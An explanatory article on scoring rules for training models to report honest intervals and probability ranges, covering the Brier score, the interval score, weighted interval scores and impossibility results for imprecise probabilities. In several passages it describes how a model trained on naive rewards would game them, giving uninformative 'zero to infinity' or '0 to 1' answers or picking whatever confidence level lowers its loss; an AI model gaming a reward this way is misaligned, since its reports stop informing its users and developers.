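# Can training reward a model for honestly reporting ranges rather than single numbers?

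## What does it mean to reward an honest range?

Forecasters, whether people or AI models, often express uncertainty as a range instead of a single number. This can be an interval for a quantity or a range of probabilities for an event. An interval is a pair of numbers meant to contain an unknown value with a stated probability. For example, a model that does not know the distance between two towns might answer "between 40 and 70 km, with 90% confidence". A range of probabilities gives a lower and an upper probability for one event, such as "rain tomorrow is between 40% and 70% likely". Forecasters use one when the evidence does not support a single probability.

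Measuring a road shows whether its length falls within an estimate of 40 to 70 km, but tomorrow's weather can't show whether the chance of rain was between 40% and 70%, because we will only see whether it rained.

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding some outputs over others, so it matters whether any reward is highest when a model gives an honest range. The theory of such rewards comes from meteorology, statistics and philosophy, and it starts with forecasts that give a single probability.

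### Scoring a single probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. The best-known one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing ways of marking forecasts led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Brier's own version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

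A forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60% and wants the lowest score on average. The table gives the score for three possible reports.

| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score, believing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The last column weights the rain score by 0.6 and the dry score by 0.4. Reporting 90% gives a very good score if it rains, but the forecaster expects a dry day four times in ten, and the 0.81 penalty on those days outweighs the gain on rainy days. The general formula shows that 60% is the best report. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q.

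Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Mitchell and Ferro, gives the example of the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 60% then expects a score of 0.48 from saying 60% and 0.40 from saying 100%. The best report is 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it, so forecasters would express a certainty they do not have.

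Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honestly reporting one's belief is among the best reports, judged by that belief, and strictly proper if it is the only best report. The Brier score, for example, is strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine a rule that gives every belief a score of 7, whatever happens. That rule is proper, since honesty does as well as anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest.

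Mitchell and Ferro treat a score as a loss, where lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats it as a reward, where higher is better. Changing the sign converts one into the other without changing which report is best. With the Brier score as a reward, the forecaster described above gets an average of −0.24 for saying 60% and −0.33 for saying 90%. Below, scores are losses in theoretical arguments and rewards in training.

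All of this takes for granted that the forecaster has one probability with which to compute the expected loss.

### Why anyone would want a range of probabilities

Some probability ranges are only rounded numbers. Weather offices publish forecasts such as a 10-20% chance of rain, and Mitchell and Ferro study a forecaster who has an exact probability in mind but must pick a range from a fixed list. Strictly proper scores exist for that task. The problem is harder when the forecaster has no exact number to round.

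Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn of ten balls. An onlooker saw three red balls go in and knows nothing about the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball next is at least 0.3 and could be as high as 1, so the evidence supports the range [0.3, 1]. Treating each unknown ball as equally likely to be red or not red gives a single number, 65%. But if the onlooker assumes three equally likely colours instead of two, the answer is 53%. The single number depends on how the onlooker lists the possibilities, which is not evidence about the urn.

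Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a second example, in which one person has tossed a coin many times and judged it fair, while another calls a coin fair without having seen it. Both may say that heads has a 50% chance, although the first has good evidence and the second has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how a theory with ranges can distinguish the two cases by assigning exactly 0.5 to the tested coin and [0, 1] to the unseen one.

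People's choices can reflect the distinction between a range and a single probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". With a single probability for each color, the first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no such set of probabilities fits both. A range from 0 to 2/3 for blue can fit both if the person also dislikes unknown odds. According to the encyclopedia, some experiments find this pattern less common than people usually suppose.

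Giving a range can also reflect clear thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that declining to name one number can express "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

Defenders of single probabilities argue that the difference in evidence between the two coins shows in how easily the probability of heads moves. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One toss that lands heads then moves the probability for the unseen coin from 50% to 67%. For a coin that has already shown 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves it from 50% to about 50.5%. This captures the difference in evidence, but as the encyclopedia points out, it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin, since the expected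 winnings are the same.

Ranges also have problems. A forecaster who starts from [0, 1] can get stuck there, because however much ordinary evidence comes in, some starting probability in the range leads to any given final probability. New information can also widen a range. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone picks a statement that the forecaster knows nothing about. They write either the statement or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. The forecaster cannot see which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement showing, which means it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. The forecaster's probability for heads therefore goes from exactly 50% to [0, 1]. Philosophers still argue over whether this is a defect or the correct response. The case for ranges seems strongest where the evidence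 is plainly thin, as with the urn, and how far it extends beyond such cases is unsettled.

### What a set of beliefs leaves undecided

Theorists represent imprecise beliefs by a credal set, the set of probability distributions that a forecaster has not ruled out, like a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. For a single event, the credal set reduces to a range of probabilities, although the set can have gaps. For example, a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin might have a 25% or a 75% chance of heads and nothing in between. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, treat two sets as the same belief if they give the same span of expected scores for every possible scoring rule and report. They prove that filling in a set's gaps leaves the belief unchanged under this definition.

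A single probability ranks all of a person's options by expected result, but a credal set generally does not. Singh and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Suppose a farmer with this belief has hay lying in the field. Rain would spoil the hay, a loss of 10. Covering it costs 6.5 whatever the weather, and selling it at once means a loss of 8.

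Covering the hay is better than selling it at every probability in the range. Leaving it out has an expected loss of 5 at a 50% chance of rain, which is better than covering, but 7 at a 70% chance, which is worse. So the range ranks covering above selling but doesn't rank covering against leaving the hay out. Those two options aren't tied, because lowering the expected loss from covering slightly, to 6.4, would break a tie, but here covering would still be worse at 50% and better at 70%.

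A forecaster choosing what to report is in the same position as the farmer, with reports as the options and their scores as the results. If the chance of rain is 50%, reporting 55% has a lower expected loss under the Brier score than reporting 65% (0.2525 against 0.2725), but if the chance is 70%, it has a higher one (0.2325 against 0.2125). The range [50%, 70%] therefore does not determine which report is better.

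To choose, the farmer needs a decision rule as well as a belief. The worst-case rule, called Γ-maximin in the technical literature, is to find each option's worst expected result across the distributions in the credal set, then choose the option whose worst result is best. The farmer's worst expected loss is 7 from leaving the hay and 6.5 from covering it, so the rule favours covering it. For the forecaster, it favours saying 55% over saying 65%. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes the rule as the best way to play against an opponent, "nature", who picks the distribution that is worst for the player.

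Other rules give other answers. A farmer who goes by the middle of the range expects to lose 6 by leaving the hay out, and so leaves it out, as does one who considers only the most favourable distribution. A rule called E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which rules out selling but doesn't decide between the other options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the worst-case rule with E-admissibility and a third rule. All three, they note, agree with ordinary expected value when the set contains only one distribution, so the choice between rules matters only when a belief is a range.

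The worst-case rule can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst case of −10, so someone who applies the rule to each bet separately refuses both. Accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5. Elga meant this as an argument against imprecise beliefs altogether, but critics answered with decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded the point.

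### Three meanings of honesty

An "honest" range can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

**Matching the model's belief.** Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty in the sense that the report matches the forecaster's belief. Singh and colleagues extend this to ranges. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain lies in [0.6, 0.8] is truthful only if they report exactly that range. But nobody can observe a belief directly, and it is unclear what should count as a belief in a language model.

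An honest range can also mean one that matches observed frequencies. This is usually called calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time. These forecasters may have been honest in the first sense, reporting exactly what they believed, but they were badly calibrated. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. The check is weaker for ranges of probabilities. One can collect all the days that got "40% to 70%" and see whether it rained on between 40% and 70% of them, but a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" passes every such test.

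Single probabilities have a milder version of the same problem. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but nobody learns from the forecasts which days will be wet. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that forecasts should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated. The Brier score rewards both. In Brier's example of ten forecasts with three rainy days, forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, and the actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19.

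One way to judge whether a range is honest is to compare it with the model's other behaviour. An old tradition in philosophy identifies belief with willingness to bet, so that believing something at 60% means being indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. By this standard, a person who puts the chance of rain at 40% to 70% and then pays 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has not given an honest range. The person need not be lying, because people can misjudge their own beliefs; the Stanford encyclopedia distinguishes a belief from a person's introspective access to it. A comparable test for a language model might be whether its stated range fits how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or whether it looks an answer up before acting on it.

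A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is calibrated, but if it gives the same answer on every attempt at some questions and a different one each time at others, its stated confidence does not reflect that difference.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or a person assigns that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a scoring rule, it depends only on the report and the outcome, so training favours the reports that score best on average, whether or not they match anything we could call the model's belief.

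A reward can make honesty the best policy when a model reports an interval for a quantity. Gneiting and Raftery show that the interval score, which combines the interval's width with a penalty for missing the truth, is proper. No single continuous numerical score can do the same for a range of probabilities, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, among others, have proved.

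## Can a reward make a model honest about a range for an unknown quantity?

A useful interval is narrow and contains the truth. Widening an interval makes it more likely to contain the truth but less informative. A reward therefore has to penalize both width and misses, but two obvious ways of doing this fail.

### Rewarding coverage, or charging a flat fee

Suppose a developer wants 90% intervals and rewards a model for every interval that contains the truth. The model does best by always answering "between zero and infinity". The developer could instead reward the model when exactly 90% of the intervals in a batch contain the truth. But the model can meet that target with useless answers, by giving an unlimited interval nine times in ten and an obviously wrong one the tenth time, such as 1 to 2 millimetres for the distance between two towns.

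Asking for the narrowest intervals that achieve 90% coverage on average rules out this trick but allows a subtler one. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which some steps are much harder to forecast than others and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps. The last column gives the average interval score, a loss defined below.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
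|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The intervals in the bottom row have the right coverage and the smallest width, but they shrink to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. Covering the true value at those steps requires wide intervals, so missing it there and making up the coverage on easy steps reduces the overall width.

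Another approach is to penalize each interval by its width, plus a fixed amount if it misses the true value. Suppose a model believes that a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the penalty for a miss is 50. Each extra unit of width adds 1 to the width penalty and cuts the chance of a miss by one percentage point, which lowers the expected miss penalty by only 0.5. The best report is therefore a single point. With a miss penalty of 200, each extra unit lowers the expected miss penalty by 2, so the best report is the whole range from 0 to 100. With a miss penalty of exactly 100, every interval within the range does equally well. No miss penalty makes the 80% or the 90% interval the only best report for this model.

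*Trading Bias for Precision* (Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, 2008) shows that, in general, the best report with a fee of c is the set of values where the probability density (probability per unit of length) is above 1/c. The total probability in that set depends on the belief. The table shows this for a bell-shaped (normal) belief and a fee of 10.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Width of the best interval | Chance that it contains the truth |
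|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 76% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

Under a flat penalty for each miss, the model's best interval widens as the model becomes less sure, then narrows, and then collapses to a point. Minimising average width at a fixed average coverage is mathematically the same as applying a flat penalty, so the narrowest-on-average intervals in the simulation follow the same formula, with a penalty of about 18.

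*A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) studies this behaviour and suggests changing the loss. One of its proposals divides the width by the sum of the width and a constant, so that the penalty for width never exceeds the penalty for a miss. This prevents the collapse to a point. But *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) shows that the coverage of the best interval still depends on the belief. For the uniform belief above, the best report under this loss is always the whole range.

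### The interval score

The interval score works because its penalty grows with the size of the miss. For an interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the loss is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero when the true value is inside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds 10 to the penalty. For a 90% interval, each unit adds 20. Gneiting and Raftery trace the formula to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many people call it the Winkler score.

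Take the uniform belief between 0 and 100 again, and suppose the developer asks for an 80% interval.

| Report | Chance of containing the truth | Width | Expected penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 90 | 80% | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 to 80 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | 20 | 160 | 180 |

If the model reports "10 to 90", the truth falls below 10 one time in ten, by 5 units on average. The average penalty for such a miss is 50, which adds 5 to the expected loss. Misses above 90 add another 5. The report "0 to 80" has the same width and coverage, but its misses are all on one side and are larger on average, so its expected penalty is twice as high.

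A little calculus shows that this pattern holds for any belief. Let Y be the unknown quantity and P the forecaster's probability. Raising the upper end u by a tiny amount adds that amount to the width. It also reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount whenever Y is above u. Lowering the lower end l has the mirror-image effect. The expected loss L therefore changes at these rates:

∂L/∂u = 1 − (2/α) × P(Y > u)

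∂L/∂l = −1 + (2/α) × P(Y < l)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives P(Y > u) = α/2 and P(Y < l) = α/2, so the best endpoints are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For an 80% interval, these are the 10% and 90% quantiles. They minimize the expected loss because P(Y > u) falls as u rises, so raising u reduces the expected loss until u reaches the 90% quantile and increases it after that.

The interval no longer collapses to a point. If the model's belief is normally distributed, the best 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so a model that is four times as unsure reports an interval four times as wide. In the simulation, the true quantiles get the best average score even though some other intervals are narrower.

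Neither derivative depends on the other endpoint, so each endpoint can be optimized separately. Statisticians use the quantile loss, or pinball loss, to reward honest reports of a single quantile. For the quantile at level τ, the penalty is τ for each unit by which the truth exceeds the report and 1 − τ for each unit by which the truth falls below it. At the 90% level, the penalty per unit is nine times as large for a report that is too low as for one that is too high, so the best report is one that the truth exceeds only one time in ten.

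The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for the two endpoints, multiplied by 2/α. Suppose the report is "10 to 90" and the truth is 95. The loss for the lower endpoint is 0.1 × 85 = 8.5, and the loss for the upper endpoint is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. They add up to 13, and multiplying by 10 gives 130. The original formula gives the same answer, a width of 80 plus a penalty of 10 × 5.

Other formulas also make these quantiles the best report. For example, one can apply an increasing function to the endpoints and the truth before computing the losses. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that only the interval score, apart from changes that do not affect the ranking of reports, meets two further conditions among formulas of this type. The loss must stay the same when the interval and the truth shift by the same amount, and it must treat misses above and below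 alike.

### What the developer has to settle first

The interval score needs a confidence level fixed in advance. If a model outputs "between 40 and 70 km" and nobody has specified 80% or 90%, the formula has no value for α. A model free to choose the level would always choose the lowest one possible, because that minimizes its expected loss. For the uniform belief, the lowest achievable expected loss is 100 − 50α, which is 95 for a 90% interval, 90 for an 80% interval and 50 for a single point at the median. Multiplying the score by α/2 reverses the incentive, so the model would always choose the highest level possible.

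The developer must also decide how to split the misses between outcomes below the interval and outcomes above it. Askanazi and colleagues point out that different penalties for the two kinds of miss lead to different quantiles. A penalty of 20 for each unit the outcome falls below the interval and about 6.7 for each unit above it leads to the 5% and 85% quantiles, which also have 80% of the probability between them.

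Adding terms to the reward can mean that an honest range no longer scores best. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a six-component reward for training a model that analyses tables of data. One component is based on the interval score, and others deal separately with width and coverage. Suppose we take the interval score for an 80% interval and add a further penalty of half the width. The best upper endpoint u then satisfies 1.5 = 10 × P(Y > u), so the best interval leaves out 15% of the probability on each side and has 70% coverage. A coverage term can favour a wider interval, so the best interval under the combined reward depends on the weights.

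The choice of scale also affects the penalty for errors, but not the honest answer. If 2,000 is the 5% quantile of a quantity, the logarithm of 2,000 is the 5% quantile of its logarithm. Suppose a model gives 2,000 to 4,000 as a 90% interval. The loss is 2,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 22,000 if the truth is 1,000 and 2,000 + 20 × 4,000 = 82,000 if the truth is 8,000, although both misses are by a factor of two. Measured in doublings, the interval is one unit wide and both misses are one unit, so the loss is 21 in each case.

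A forum post, *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, recommends taking logarithms of positive quantities so that the lower bound still matters. Logarithms also stop questions with huge answers from dominating the average. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on powers of ten and found that intervals with a stated 99% confidence contained the truth only about 65% of the time.

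These differences in weight would not matter if a forecaster could report the right quantiles for every question, but real forecasting systems involve compromises. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, based on five runs of a weather model whose results were too similar. They widened all the forecasts by the same factor. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at a factor of 2.11, but the interval score was best at 1.72, where coverage was lower. For 50% intervals, the two factors were 1.78 and 1.56.

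A single factor cannot correct each forecast separately, which is probably why the two goals conflicted. The same could happen to a language model that cannot yet tell hard questions from easy ones. Given what a model believes, reporting an honest range earns the best expected interval score, but this does not guarantee that a partly trained model's ranges will have the stated coverage.

### Why not ask for the shortest interval?

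A central interval leaves out equal probability on each side, and it is not always the shortest interval with the required coverage. Suppose a model's belief about the wait for a bus is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so that short waits are more likely than long ones. The central 80% interval runs from about 1 to 23 minutes. The interval from 0 to 16 minutes also contains 80% of the probability and is 6 minutes shorter, but the central interval has the lower expected loss under the interval score, 32.5 against 36.1.

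Askanazi and colleagues give an example of a worse mismatch, with another lopsided belief and a target of 75% coverage. An interval of width 0.19 with only 70% coverage gets a better (lower) expected score, 0.26, than the shortest interval with the correct coverage, which has a width of 0.13 and a score of 0.29. The score works as designed, since it rewards closeness to particular quantiles, but someone who wanted short intervals with the right coverage would find the ranking perverse.

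Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for wide classes of beliefs, no score can reward the shortest interval. They use an example from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash. Belief A spreads 80% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest between 2 and 5, so its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1. Belief B spreads the 80% evenly between 0 and 2 instead, so its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2.

A mixture with 99% weight on A and 1% on B has 79.6% of its probability in the interval [0, 1], just short of the target. Almost none of the probability lies between 1 and 2, so the shortest interval that reaches 80% jumps to [0, 2]. The same jump happens however small the weight on B.

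Expected scores cannot jump like this, because a report's expected score under a mixture of A and B is the weighted average of its expected scores under each. If "0 to 1" has a strictly better expected score than "0 to 2" under A, it is still better when the weight on B is small enough. But "0 to 2" is the correct answer for every such mixture, so any score that rewards the shortest interval under A gives the wrong incentive for mixtures close to A.

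This argument works only for beliefs with sharp edges, but Brehmer and Gneiting extended the result to many others, including beliefs about counts. They did not settle whether it holds for mixtures of normal distributions. For a single normal distribution, or any symmetric belief with one peak, the problem disappears because the central interval is also the shortest.

A developer also cannot ask for "any interval with exactly 80% probability", because Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score makes all such intervals, and only those, the best reports. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a score can reward a forecaster for reporting the complete collection of intervals with at least 80% probability. Instead of two numbers, the forecaster would have to give, for every possible lower end,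 the smallest upper end that makes the probability at least 80%.

If the width matters most, a simpler method is for the developer to fix it and ask the model where to put the interval, for example "name the 10 km range most likely to contain the answer". If the reward is 1 when the range contains the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the model does best by reporting honestly. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that this is essentially the only score that works for the task. But the user can no longer judge from the width how unsure the model is.

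A smaller difficulty is that when the unknown quantity is a count, several intervals can have the same expected score. In one of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have the same expected interval score at the 80% level, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the shortest one.

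Askanazi and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that forecasters should report full distributions, for which good scores exist, instead of intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting also call full distributions the "gold standard", but they prefer central intervals to the shortest ones when forecasters do give intervals. A central interval seems more practical than a full distribution for training a model to answer in a sentence, provided the question specifies which interval to give.

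### Several intervals at once

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which supplied the data for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's forecasting page. Nobody knew in advance how large the numbers would become, so it was hard to define fixed categories for teams to assign probabilities to. The hub instead asked for a median and eleven central intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%, which together make 23 quantiles.

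Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine interval scores into a weighted interval score. They multiply each interval score by its α/2, add half the distance between the median and the truth, and divide the total by the number of intervals plus one half. With a median of 50, a single 80% interval from 10 to 90 and a truth of 95, the score is (0.5 × 45 + 0.1 × 130) / 1.5, or about 23.7. This equals twice the average quantile loss over the three reported quantiles, so a model still scores best on average by reporting the quantiles it believes. With many evenly spaced levels, the score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which statisticians use to evaluate whole distributions.

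The weighted interval score gives credit for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, is slightly better for the forecast centred on 60 because that forecast is more spread out. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, is 87.8 for the forecast centred on 80 and 103.9 for the other. If the count were hospital beds, planning for the 95% quantile would have meant 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other, so the forecast with the better weighted interval score would also have left the hospital better prepared.

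The hub also combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated both the ensemble and the individual forecasts. Forecasters still use the weighted interval score now that the emergency is over. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* uses it to evaluate forecasts of US influenza admissions from 2022 to 2025, and reports the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals separately.

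Scores tend to be lower when case counts are low, so researchers often compare forecasts by the ratio of their scores on shared dates, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* does for COVID-19 ensembles. This ratio is reasonable for analysing past forecasts but risky as a reward. Gneiting and Raftery warn that measuring a proper score relative to a reference forecast generally makes it improper.

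### One distribution behind every interval

The derivation of the interval score uses a single probability, P(Y > u), for each value of u, so it assumes that the forecaster has one precise distribution. The interval summarises how spread out that distribution is. If a forecaster cannot decide between a uniform belief on 0 to 100 and one on 50 to 150, the best 80% interval is 10 to 90 under the first and 60 to 140 under the second, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

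Intervals can still show some of the difference between a tested coin and an unseen one. For the number of heads in 100 tosses, a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair gives a central 90% interval of 42 to 58. One who treats every possible bias as equally likely gives 5 to 95. Each forecaster has a single probability distribution, and anyone can check the intervals by tossing the coin 100 times. But for the number of heads in one toss, both forecasters give the same interval, 0 to 1.

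The same happens with tomorrow's rain. Suppose a model reports a probability range of 0.4 to 0.7, and the developer applies the interval score at the 80% level, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The outcome always falls outside the interval, so the loss is 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.3 if it rains and 0.3 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.3 if it does not. The report "0 to 1" has a loss of 1 either way. It is the best report for any chance of rain between 10% and 90%, so a model trained this way would learn to give that uninformative answer to almost every yes-or-no question.

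## Why can no single score reward an honest range of probabilities?

On a yes-or-no question, the interval score favours the empty answer "0 to 1", so a developer who wants honest ranges of probabilities needs a different formula. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no scoring rule for such ranges can be real-valued, continuous and strictly proper at once. A real-valued rule gives each report one ordinary number for each outcome, and if the rule is also continuous, a tiny change in the report never makes that number jump.

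### From bets to scores

Seidenfeld and colleagues approached the question through betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A range of probabilities can be expressed as two prices. Someone whose range for rain is 40% to 70% would buy the ticket at 40 cents or less, sell it at 70 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

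A bookmaker may have reason to misstate prices, though. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe one who thinks an event 50% likely and is confident that the customer thinks it 75% likely. The bookmaker announces 70%, and the customer buys at the inflated price. A bookmaker who announces separate buying and selling prices can also set them further apart than their beliefs warrant, and so accept only very favourable bets. De Finetti turned to the Brier score partly because a forecaster scored by a formula has no opponent to outguess. Seidenfeld and colleagues asked whether a formula could also elicit honest ranges.

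A range of probabilities does not rank every pair of reports, so the question makes sense only with a rule for choosing between them. Seidenfeld and colleagues allowed any rule that agrees with ordinary expected loss when the range shrinks to a single number, and that respects comparisons which hold whatever happens. If one report has a lower loss than another both when it rains and when it stays dry, the forecaster must not choose the other. If its loss is never higher, it must be an acceptable alternative to the other. The worst-case rule and many others meet these conditions, so the theorem does not depend on how cautious the forecaster is.

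### The curve of single-number reports

Every report has two possible losses, one if it rains and one if it stays dry. Under the Brier score, the loss for "50%" is 0.25 either way, and the loss for "60%" is 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. If we plot the rain loss on one axis and the dry loss on the other, the single-number reports form a continuous curve from (1, 0) for "0%" to (0, 1) for "100%". The curve bends towards the corner where both losses are zero.

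Other strictly proper scores give curves of the same general kind. Seidenfeld and colleagues use a formula that Schervish proved in 1989, which in its simplest form gives these losses for a report of x:

if the event happens: g₁(x) = g₁(1) + ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) λ(t) dt

if it does not: g₀(x) = g₀(0) + ∫₀ˣ t λ(t) dt

Here the designer of the score can choose any weight λ that is positive over every stretch of probabilities. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. Raising the report slightly above x lowers the rain loss in proportion to 1 − x and raises the dry loss in proportion to x. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is x, these two changes cancel in expectation, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving the report.

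Now suppose the developer wants to add the report "40% to 70%" and has to choose its pair of losses. A pair of 0.20 and 0.20 lies below the Brier curve. A forecaster who believes exactly 50% would then expect to lose 0.25 by reporting 50% and only 0.20 by reporting the range, so the score would reward them for being falsely vague. A pair exactly on the curve is a little better, but a forecaster whose probability corresponds to that point would expect the same loss from reporting either that probability or the range, so the score would not be strictly proper.

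That leaves pairs above the curve, such as a loss of 0.25 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry. Saying "52%" does better in both cases, with losses of about 0.23 and 0.27. A forecaster who really believes "40% to 70%" is therefore certain to do better by saying "52%" than by reporting the range.

The same thing happens with any range and any continuous, strictly proper curve. Call the range's losses a (rain) and b (dry). The rain loss of a single-number report changes continuously, from its lowest value at "100%" to its highest at "0%", so some number x has a rain loss of exactly a. (If a is higher than the rain loss of every single number, "0%" already beats the range in both outcomes.) A forecaster who believes x must expect a lower loss from x than from the range:

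x·a + (1 − x)·g₀(x) < x·a + (1 − x)·b

The first terms cancel, leaving g₀(x) < b. So x ties with the range if it rains and beats it if it stays dry, and a number slightly above x beats the range in both cases. This argument holds wherever the range begins and ends, and whatever the forecaster believes. The problem arises because the score must also reward honesty from forecasters who report a single number.

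### Two attempts to make room for ranges

A range can be scored by whichever end turns out better, but the developer then has to add a penalty for width, because "0% to 100%" would otherwise lose nothing whatever happens. Before the penalty, the loss is the squared distance from the upper end to 1 if it rains, and the square of the lower end if it stays dry. For example, "40% to 70%" loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry. The table compares "25% to 75%" with "50%" for three penalties. Each loss in the table is the same whether or not it rains.

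| Charge per unit of width | Loss for "25% to 75%" | Loss for "50%" | Who has a reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1625 | 0.25 | A forecaster who believes 50% |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither, but neither has a reason to be honest |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | A forecaster who believes 25% to 75% |

Seidenfeld and colleagues give the case in the bottom row. Changing the charge only changes which of the two forecasters has the wrong incentive.

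The better-end loss can still detect ranges that contradict each other. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each of them a 55% to 80% chance. The lower ends add up to 165%, but the three probabilities must add up to 100%. Giving each candidate 25% to 50] instead keeps the ranges equally wide and cuts the total loss from 0.645 to 0.375 whoever wins. Seidenfeld and colleagues use such comparisons to test consistency, counting a forecast as faulty only if a rival at least as precise beats it in every outcome. Passing the test does not show that a range is honest, since someone can report consistent ranges that they do not believe.

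Their other example gives each end of the range its own Brier score. For a report from r to s, the lower part of the loss is (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 + r² if it stays dry. The upper part is 1 + (1 − s)² if it rains and s² if it stays dry. Under the worst-case rule, each part alone rewards an honest report of its end, so adding them seems the obvious way to reward both.

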